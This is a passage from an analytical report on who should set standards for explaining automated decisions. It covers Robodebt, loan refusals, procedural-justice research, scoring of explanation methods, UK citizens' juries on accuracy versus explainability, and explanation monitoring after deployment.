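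Under Vredenburgh's test, a deployer can object that a form of explanation is too expensive, but someone else has to decide whether the objection is reasonable. European law already treats trade secrets this way.

### A welfare debt and a refused loan

In Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme, an automated system used people's annual income to check whether they had received too much in benefits. It assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and then lost her job. She claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reported no income. The system would average her earnings to 1,000 dollars a fortnight over the whole year, flag her for underreporting income, and calculate that she owed money.

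Robodebt used a simple formula that anyone could have explained accurately in two sentences. According to Lazar, a later class action showed that the system applied a rule it should not have applied. An expert who checked only whether the letters to claimants described the calculation correctly would have missed this. Vredenburgh notes that once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own cases. The claimant and the community needed much the same information.

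Their needs diverge more in the case of a refused loan. The table gives a plausible version of what each party would ask for.

| | Welfare debt | Refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | How the office calculated the debt, and what evidence would disprove it | Every important factor that might rest on an error |
| Expert | A letter that correctly describes the calculation | Any of the four faithful explanations |
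| Community | The legal authority for assuming a steady income | Evidence that the lender treats similar applicants alike |
| Deployer | A cheap letter that leaves the recipient to prove her income | A short letter that reveals little about the model |

A letter to one applicant can't show that a lender treats similar people alike, because that requires data about many applicants. The public also includes the lender's other customers, who may want some details kept secret if revealing them would let dishonest applicants push up defaults and interest rates. An applicant with a false late payment on file may need one of those details. The community might sacrifice her interest to that of the other customers if it set the standard alone, but leaving the
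 decision only to refused applicants might mean ignoring the higher rates that others would pay.

I don't expect any one group to have the best claim to decide every question. Experts are best placed to reject unfaithful explanations, and deployers are best placed to say what an explanation would cost. What an explanation should enable people to do is a political question, and a public authority has the strongest claim to decide it if it hears affected people and protects those with the most serious complaints.

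### Whether welfare offices and banks must meet the same standard

Vredenburgh and Lazar both think that private organisations can face demands for legitimacy too. Those demands depend on how much power an organisation has and whether people can avoid that power. A welfare office acts in citizens' name, can take money from them, and has no competitor, so it needs both legal authority for the rule it applies and an adequate explanation of how it applied that rule.

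A single lender in a competitive market has less power. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses one in five good applicants. If their errors are independent, all five will refuse only about 0.03% of good applicants (0.2⁵). If they all buy the same score from one supplier and use the same pass mark, they will all refuse the same 20%. The supplier then largely determines who gets credit, so its power is closer to the welfare office's. Vredenburgh similarly argues that individual explanations of any one set of criteria matter less where banks use different scoring models.

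Governments also delegate power to companies. Lazar's example is online copyright. Platforms escape liability for pirated material if they remove it promptly, so they have a reason to remove too much. He argues that they in effect rewrite copyright law without authorisation.

The same questions therefore apply to public and private deployers, but the two must answer them differently. A lender may choose its own scoring rule within the law, because not every bank policy needs democratic approval. It should not also choose the minimum explanation it must give, because applicants rely on that explanation to find out whether the lender broke the law. American credit law roughly follows this division, although it still lets the lender choose the baseline against which it explains a decision.

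### Why people accept decisions

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and about half of them again a year later. Their views of the authorities' legitimacy predicted their obedience to the law better than their fear of punishment did. Those views depended more on whether the authorities had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted. Tyler's study belongs to a field called procedural justice. Its lesson for AI, as Abiri summarises it in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), is that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions if they have had a say, been treated with respect and been given reasons they can understand.

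People who already trust the police may remember their treatment as fairer, so interviews cannot fully separate cause and effect, but experiments can. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec gave about 100 students in an online course different information about how their grades were calculated. Students whose grades were lower than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of the procedure. Adding more detail about the grades removed that benefit. A university that chose its explanations by how much students trusted the system would therefore have withheld accurate information.

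People can also respond to signs of fair procedure even when the institution offers them little protection. Abiri describes an experiment in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which legal form without guaranteed rights or independent courts made policies, even online censorship, seem more legitimate. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect than legal form.

Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, see a similar danger in explainable AI. In law, giving reasons is supposed to improve decisions, respect the person affected, help her challenge the outcome and strengthen the decision-maker's authority. They argue that explanation tools are very good at strengthening authority but mostly fail at the other three, so organisations could use them to win trust they haven't earned.

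### Explanations with no content

A 1978 experiment suggests that a reason may need little content. Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. The table shows how many agreed.

| Reason given | 5 pages to copy | 20 pages to copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

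A reason that added nothing worked as well as a real one when the request was small, but had no effect when it was large.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty explanations in a prototype that recommended food. Thirty people saw recommendations with a real explanation, an empty one or none. Empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as real ones. With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference, and a poor meal suggestion matters less than a refused loan. The photocopier results suggest that an empty letter might not satisfy someone who has lost a lot. Still, an explanation can raise acceptance in some situations without telling people anything.

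### Why acceptance cannot be the test

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them by mistake, and tries out two letters:

| | Specific letter | Reassuring letter |
|---|---|---|
| People who complain | 100 | 20 |
| People who accept the refusal | 90% | 98% |
| Wrongly refused people who complain | 40 | 5 |
| Wrongly refused people who do not | 10 | 45 |

If we judged explanations by whether people accept them, the reassuring letter would score best because it stops people from discovering mistakes. The figures are invented, but any measure that counts silence as success has this problem. Such a measure also gives a good explanation a low score whenever the explanation reveals something people rightly object to, as happened with the counsellor who asked Schmude and colleagues about "regional labour market".

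Acceptance is still worth measuring, because when many people reject an explanation, they may have noticed something the deployer missed. Lazar also thinks that people who cannot tell whether others treat them as equals are not in fact equals, though he doesn't think that believing they are treated as equals is enough. Widespread anger is therefore a reason to re-examine a standard, but its absence does not show that the standard is adequate.

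### Opacity as a defect of legitimacy

Abiri argues that opacity itself makes an AI system less legitimate, even if the system is accurate and safe. If people cannot find out why a system made a decision, its correct decisions look as arbitrary as its mistakes. He thinks social media shows that being useful is not enough to make a system legitimate. Platforms gave people new ways to speak and organise, yet many questioned why a few companies should make the rules.

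Where explaining every output is impossible, Abiri would accept published principles about what a system is for and what it will not do, short letters giving reasons for important decisions, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. He also wants people to be able to see who wrote the rules. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, publishes reasoned opinions much as a court does. Abiri thinks such opinions can make the application of the rules less arbitrary but cannot show why Meta should have the power to set them.

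Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is rightful, which this report calls perceived legitimacy. This weakens the argument, because an empty explanation would repair the defect as long as nobody recognised it as empty. He warns against "legitimacy-washing", where companies publish rules that change nothing, but he says that such displays lower perceived legitimacy when people recognise that they are for show, so his warning does not cover displays that successfully deceive people.

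Lazar's version avoids this problem. If citizens must be able to find out whether an organisation governs them rightfully, a false impression does not help them, however many people share it. Opacity is then a defect because it prevents citizens from checking, whether or not they mind. This argument is stronger, but it applies only to organisations that govern people, and a small lender could deny that it governs anyone.

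### Accuracy, appeal and the power to refuse

Some philosophers think all this attaches too much importance to explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. In their view, explanations of individual decisions, explanations based on public reason, and accounts of whole systems are each superfluous, unobtainable or inferior to other ways of protecting people. They also see no reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on science.

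Alex London makes the case for accuracy with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century because they knew it worked, even though they didn't know how. Most patients would prefer an effective treatment nobody understands to a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual. Doctors can test treatments in trials, patients generally have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. A court that detains a defendant never learns whether he would have committed a crime if released. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid, and the lender's interests partly conflict with hers.

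Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, replies that even if only results matter, people can still make inaccurate decisions with an accurate model. In one experiment he cites, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with it. In another, recruiters did worse with a more accurate system than with a less accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

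Buijsman concedes that feature attributions and counterfactuals have done little to solve this problem, though a few explanations designed for particular tasks have helped. He also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results, the argument from results no longer counts against it. He therefore asks for an explanation of the decision rather than of the AI. An organisation could use an opaque system in a supporting role, as long as a person can explain the decision without referring to the system's output. A lender, for example, could not refuse people mainly because of the system's score.

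The sceptics' case for appeals is stronger. A wrongly refused applicant may care more about getting a fresh decision from a competent person than an explanation of the first one. But Vredenburgh points out that an appeal is of little use to people who don't know whether they have grounds for one, and that an explanation is of little use without a way to appeal. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. Counting successful appeals cannot show how rare these cases are, because people seldom appeal against errors they never learn of.

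Being able to refuse an automated decision can protect people even when nobody can explain the system. A borrower who can ask a loan officer to assess her instead has less need to understand the model. To choose sensibly, she still needs to know that the lender uses one and roughly how its assessment differs from the officer's. And a claimant who refuses a welfare office's automated check may lose her income unless the law requires the office to assess her another way.

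## Procedures for sharing the decision

Procedures are needed for experts to reject unfaithful explanations and for a public authority to hear affected people before it sets a standard. Researchers, companies and regulators have proposed or tried at least five. In their usual form, all of them leave the final decision to the deployer or a public body.

| Procedure | Who takes part | What they can decide | Who can overrule them |
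|---|---|---|---|
| Layered explanations | Each reader | Which of the available versions to read | The deployer, which writes the versions |
| Co-design | People the designer invites | What to suggest about content and wording | The designer or deployer |
| Scoring | Whoever rates the methods and sets the weights | Which method ranks first | The deployer's management |
| Citizens' jury | Selected members of the public | How to answer the question put to them | The body that commissioned the jury |
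| Continuing audit | Mostly compliance staff, lawyers and engineers | When explanations have become too poor | The deployer, unless a regulator steps in |

### Layered explanations

A lender can put a short answer first and let readers open more detailed ones. According to the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), people from industry suggested such a hierarchy so that each reader could choose the most useful level of detail. Some financial firms already do something similar. A practitioner interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* requires more rigorous explanations for riskier systems, while the end user gets an intentionally simple answer, such as "no, because your balance is too low".

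A refused loan applicant might see income and late payments named in the first layer, the points lost for each in the second, and the scoring rule in the third. A single explanation would then no longer have to serve both applicants who want one tip and applicants with errors in their files. But the lender still writes the first layer, and many readers will stop there. If that layer mentions only income, an applicant whose file wrongly lists a late payment has little reason to read on.

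Layers can also contradict one another if different methods produce them. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes drawing every reader's explanation from one maintained record. The core of the record is a set of readable rules that must give the same output as the model in every case observed so far. When a new case breaks the match, an algorithm revises the rules and documents the change so that an outside auditor can follow it. The paper does not claim that the rules show how the model reached its outputs. It also assumes that the model stays fixed, whereas lenders update theirs.

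People who can choose among several explanations may not know which one answers their question. *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (Vlases and Morrison, 2026) proposes letting them ask in ordinary language and having a group of language models pick the method. An applicant could then ask "did my address count against me?" without knowing what a feature attribution is. The tool's builder would still decide which methods the models can choose from.

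### Co-design

In co-design, the people who will use or receive an explanation help design it. The air traffic controllers and welfare counsellors described earlier did this in their own fields. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) offer designers three starting questions: who needs the explanation, what needs explaining, and how to deliver it. They sort people into developers, operators (such as doctors), validators (such as auditors) and subjects (such as patients), and match explanation methods to each group.

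Their main example is an imaginary hospital with a model that predicts which heart-failure patients will be readmitted within 30 days. The "who" is the clinician. The "what" is a SHAP attribution for the individual patient, because the hospital has little money for computing. The "how" is a one-sentence summary with a bar chart whose top factors are a recent emergency admission (+0.24), low sodium (+0.18) and high blood pressure (+0.15).

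Dhar and colleagues criticise their own design at each step. Choosing the clinician leaves out the patient, who has the most at stake. The attribution may also make the effects of poverty look like neutral medical facts, since earlier hospital stays can reflect poor access to medication, which a patient might have pointed out if included.

The example has another flaw, which they don't mention. The summary gives "multiple prior readmissions" as the third reason, but the chart gives high blood pressure. A clinician could not tell which was right. Testing the explanation with a few clinicians would probably have exposed the mismatch.

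The three questions can make a designer notice whom she has left out, but she answers them herself. Nothing obliges her to invite the patient or follow the patient's advice. Dhar and colleagues want people to take part during prototyping and after deployment, and they warn that participation can become a token gesture.

### Scoring and its weights

Scoring looks more impartial. A team rates each explanation method for each group of stakeholders, multiplies each rating by that group's weight and adds up the results. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) do this in *Explainability Solution Space* for three groups: compliance staff and regulators, users, and developers. An invented example with ratings out of ten shows how much the result depends on the weights. In the last two columns, the favoured group has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each.

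| | Compliance | Users | Developers | Equal weights | Users favoured | Compliance favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5.7 | 5.4 | **6.6** |
| Feature attribution | 6 | 4 | 9 | **6.3** | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Counterfactual | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5.3 | **6.8** | 4.8 |

Each method wins under one set of weights, even though the ratings stay the same. Equal weights are no more neutral than the others. They favour the attribution, which users rate at 4, because developers rate it so highly. A team could prevent this by requiring a rating of at least 5 from every group, but that would rule out every method here, since at least one group rates each method below 5. Requiring at least 5 from users alone would rule out only the attribution, and the rule list would then win under equal weights.

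Mestre and colleagues apply their method to a typical bank system that blocks suspicious card payments. They rate five explanation methods from 1 to 5 and give compliance and users a weight of 0.4 each and developers 0.2. The three leading methods come out almost level:

| | Compliance | Users | Developers | Published weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules extracted from the model | 5.00 | 2.86 | 3.80 | **3.90** | 3.89 |
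| SHAP | 3.91 | 3.30 | 4.70 | 3.82 | **3.97** |
| Counterfactuals | 2.76 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 3.75 |

When scores are this close, small technical choices can change the ranking. Because the system blocks payments without asking a person first, Mestre and colleagues raise all user scores by 10% and all compliance scores by 15%, then cap every score at 5. Counterfactuals already had a user score of 5, so it stays the same, while SHAP's user score rises from 3.00 to 3.30. Before these adjustments, counterfactuals were ahead of SHAP overall, by 3.66 to 3.50. An adjustment meant to give users more weight therefore helped push the method that serves them best into third place. Without the cap, counterfactuals would have scored 4.00 overall and stayed ahead of SHAP.

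The ratings are also uncertain. If the extracted rules got 2 for comprehensibility instead of 3, they would fall from first place to third. Mestre and colleagues based the ratings on the literature and expert judgement, and they call the weights provisional until someone has asked the stakeholders. Their "users" are the bank's fraud analysts and customer service agents, and there is no separate score for cardholders whose payments the bank blocked.

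After taking computing costs into account, they recommend SHAP for every payment, extracted rules for weekly compliance reports, and counterfactuals only for payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews. This saves money, but a cardholder would have to dispute a decision before getting the counterfactual that might have helped her decide whether to dispute it.

Scoring can still show where the weights do not matter. Counterfactuals score at least as high as LIME for all three groups, so no set of weights could put LIME ahead on these ratings. A deployer could publish the ranking of the remaining methods under several sets of weights, which would show whose interests determined the result.

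*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) uses no weights or numbers. An assessor records how reliable the explanations are and why, whether they can be tailored to a reader, and which questions the system can answer, such as "why not?" or "what if?". Because there is no total score, strengths elsewhere cannot hide a missing answer. But if one system cannot answer "why not?" and another cannot answer "what if?", the buyer has to decide which gap is worse.

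### The UK citizens' juries

A citizens' jury brings together members of the public to hear evidence for several days and answer a policy question. In February 2019, two juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The ICO and a health research centre commissioned the juries to inform the ICO's later guidance on explaining AI.

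van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe the selection. Of 451 applicants, the organisers chose 36, 18 for each city, so that the juries roughly matched the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched them to a national survey on how comfortable people were with automated decisions. Each juror received £500 for five days. The Jefferson Center, which ran the sessions, calls the recruitment random, but 32 of the 36 had answered an advertisement on a job website. People with no time or no interest in the subject would hardly have applied.

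During the first two days, experts explained data protection law and the trade-off between accuracy and explanation. One witness then argued for putting accuracy first and another for putting explanations first. A panel of three independent people checked the materials for bias. The jurors went on to discuss four scenarios, each with the same three imaginary systems, and voted anonymously:

| | A: 75% accurate, full explanation | B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | C: 95% accurate, no explanation |
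|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Choosing A over C to get an explanation meant accepting 20 more wrong decisions in every 100, and 15 jurors still did so for offenders.

In the health scenarios, jurors thought a fast, correct answer mattered most and an explanation could come later. They noted that doctors do not usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke, and that patients often cannot change the factors involved. One compared a kidney match to a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, they thought accuracy mattered less because they doubted there was a single best candidate, and they thought rejected candidates could learn from feedback. They also worried that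 data about job applicants and offenders would be subjective or biased, and wanted explanations so people could notice and challenge this.

The lottery comparison works for the patient who gets the kidney. A patient the system passes over is in much the same position as the refused loan applicant, and may want to know whether her file was correct. Some jurors seem to have felt this, since 13 of the 36 thought it at least fairly important for people to get an explanation in the kidney scenario, though only three voted for a system that gave one.

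Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of witnesses may have contributed to the difference between scenarios. For health, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports stroke patients. For recruitment and justice, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected candidate or an offender. The jurors also influenced one another, so their votes are closer to two verdicts than to 36 independent opinions. On recruitment, 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose system B, while those in Manchester split evenly among the three systems.

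A more basic limit is that the organisers set the trade-off between accuracy and explanation. A simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, so nobody has to give up accuracy for an explanation, but the jurors could not choose that option. "Full explanation" also meant that someone could trace the system's reasoning from start to finish, so the votes do not show whether jurors would prefer a counterfactual or a list of reasons.

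van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should set different rules for different fields instead of giving everyone a right to an explanation. The votes support this where explanations really do cost accuracy. They also contrast the juries with a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI. Those physicians did not have to say what they would give up for it. The survey experiments in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* did put a trade-off to members of the public, who leaned towards accuracy as the jurors had.

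### What happened to the verdict

The jurors could only advise. A month later, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute presented the findings to three groups of data scientists, executives and lawyers, who mostly considered the jurors' demands modest and achievable. These groups also wanted guidance that was not too prescriptive. Industry was able to respond to the jurors after the jurors' five days had ended.

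No juror had wanted explanations in every context, and the ICO and the Institute concluded that one approach would not suit every decision. They therefore planned a list of explanation types for organisations to choose from, which became the six types in the 2020 guidance. The jurors had made their own judgements about four contexts, but the guidance leaves that judgement to the organisation that has to do the explaining, so an employer may give less explanation than most of the jurors would have wanted.

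### Later deliberations

More recent deliberations have mostly dealt with broader questions. RTÉ reported that an Irish jury of 24 people discussed AI in health care from September to December 2024. The jury supported early use of low-risk tools under human supervision, and stressed transparency and informed consent. This does not establish that its members cared more about openness in medicine than the British jurors did, because a general call for transparency does not show how much accuracy people would give up for it.

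In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 randomly selected residents produced 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and human control, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. *Citizens' jury wants more participation in AI research* (2025) reports that a jury in the German state of Baden-Württemberg gave the state's science minister nine recommendations. One was to set up a permanent jury on AI in transport policy, which could revisit the subject after seeing what the government had done.

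Brussels residents considered a more specific system, one that would use AI to distribute electricity during shortages. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* examines how the jury method encouraged some kinds of contribution and discouraged others. Time is one such influence, because people with less of it depend more on the organisers' summary of the issues. The participants in *Community perspectives on health AI* had a single online session of five and a half hours, while the British jurors had five days.

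### Approval without power

In 2020, Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in machine learning. Companies may ask people for their views, keep every decision for themselves, and then present the result as something the community helped make. They may also treat unpaid work, such as labelling data, as participation. Later critics, including Abeba Birhane and colleagues in 2022, also asked who benefits when AI developers invite communities to take part.

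The danger is greater for explanations because organisations already use them to win acceptance. Suppose a lender shows twenty refused applicants two draft letters, neither of which mentions late payments, and adopts the one they prefer. If anyone complains about the omission, the lender can truthfully say that applicants chose the letter, even though they had no say in what both drafts left out.

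Critics and practitioners recommend that people be brought in early enough to change the question, be paid for their time, see the evidence, and have a say that binds the organisation. The British jurors were paid and saw a good deal of evidence, but they joined after the organisers had written the scenarios, and their votes were not binding. In Colorado's public comment process, anyone can object to the text of the draft rules, but commenters get no pay or expert help.

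Giving a jury binding power is the hardest option to justify. Nobody elected the 36 jurors, and if their decisions had been binding, the rule for recruitment software would have depended on the city, with Coventry requiring partial explanations and Manchester unable to decide. But an organisation that may ignore a jury without comment has little reason to take it seriously. A legislature could instead require the authority to adopt the jury's recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing, and give the jurors a right to reply. This would keep the final decision with people voters can remove, and make it harder to use the jury for show.

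### Monitoring explanations after deployment

Whoever sets the standard, explanations that meet it on the first day may not meet it a year later, because customers' behaviour changes and companies update their models. One proposal addresses this. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, uses the term "explainability debt" for decisions that an organisation can no longer explain to the required standard. Every week, the organisation samples 500 decisions and scores the explanations for each:

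quality = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × stability

Coverage is the share of the prediction that the eight most important features account for. Consistency is how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the features. Stability is whether similar cases get similar explanations from week to week. A decision counts as debt if its best explanation scores below 0.75, or below 0.90 for payments over 10,000 dollars. With coverage of 0.9, consistency of 0.5 and stability of 0.8, an explanation scores 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.16 = 0.76, which is enough for a small payment but not for a large one.

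The other parts of TRACE forecast when debt will exceed a limit, test the most sensitive decisions daily, trace problems to particular features, check monthly whether experts accept the explanations, and trigger human review. The last part includes four remedies, from restricting the system's use to replacing the model with an interpretable one.

Pathak tested the scheme on a fraud detection system that handled 50,000 payments a day. The system's accuracy stayed at about 98% for a year, while the share of sampled decisions in debt rose from 11% to 23%. Auditors then asked about one refused payment, and the company could not explain it to the standard required. The main cause was apparently a change in how often customers made payments. This is a good reason to monitor explanations separately from accuracy.

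Several of the other figures do not fit together:

- Pathak says that TRACE predicted six months ahead when debt would pass the limit of 25%. At the stated rate of 0.8 percentage points a week, debt would have grown from 17% in week 26 to 25% by week 36, but the forecast was week 50. In week 52, when the limit was supposedly passed, debt stood at 23%.
- Payments over 10,000 dollars made up 12% of the total and supposedly accounted for 18 of the 23 percentage points of debt. They could account for 12 at most, even if the company could explain none of them.

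The claim that companies can foresee a failed audit months ahead therefore needs better evidence. Pathak also presents TRACE as a way to comply with AI Act duties that he says begin in August 2026, though the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

TRACE leaves the most important judgements to the organisation. In the case study, the compliance team, outside lawyers, engineers and business managers spent four weeks setting the thresholds. No cardholders took part. The same kinds of people would decide which payments count as sensitive and which experts to ask. A company could reduce its debt by lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70, without improving any explanations. Pathak accepts that companies might learn to raise their scores without governing their systems any better.

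The formula also reflects a view of what makes an explanation good. It penalises disagreement between SHAP and LIME, although two methods can disagree because they answer different questions. It doesn't account for whether the cardholder understood the explanation or used it to find an error. A company could add this by recording how often customers challenge a refusal after reading the explanation, and how often they are right. Dhar and colleagues recommend related measures, including logs of how people use explanations and evaluations that any stakeholder can ask to see.

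A citizens' jury or a consumer group could set the thresholds, since the arithmetic works the same whoever sets them. But its members could not choose sensibly between 0.75 and 0.90 from the numbers alone. They would need to see real explanations that scored just above and just below each threshold, and hear from people who had tried to use those explanations.
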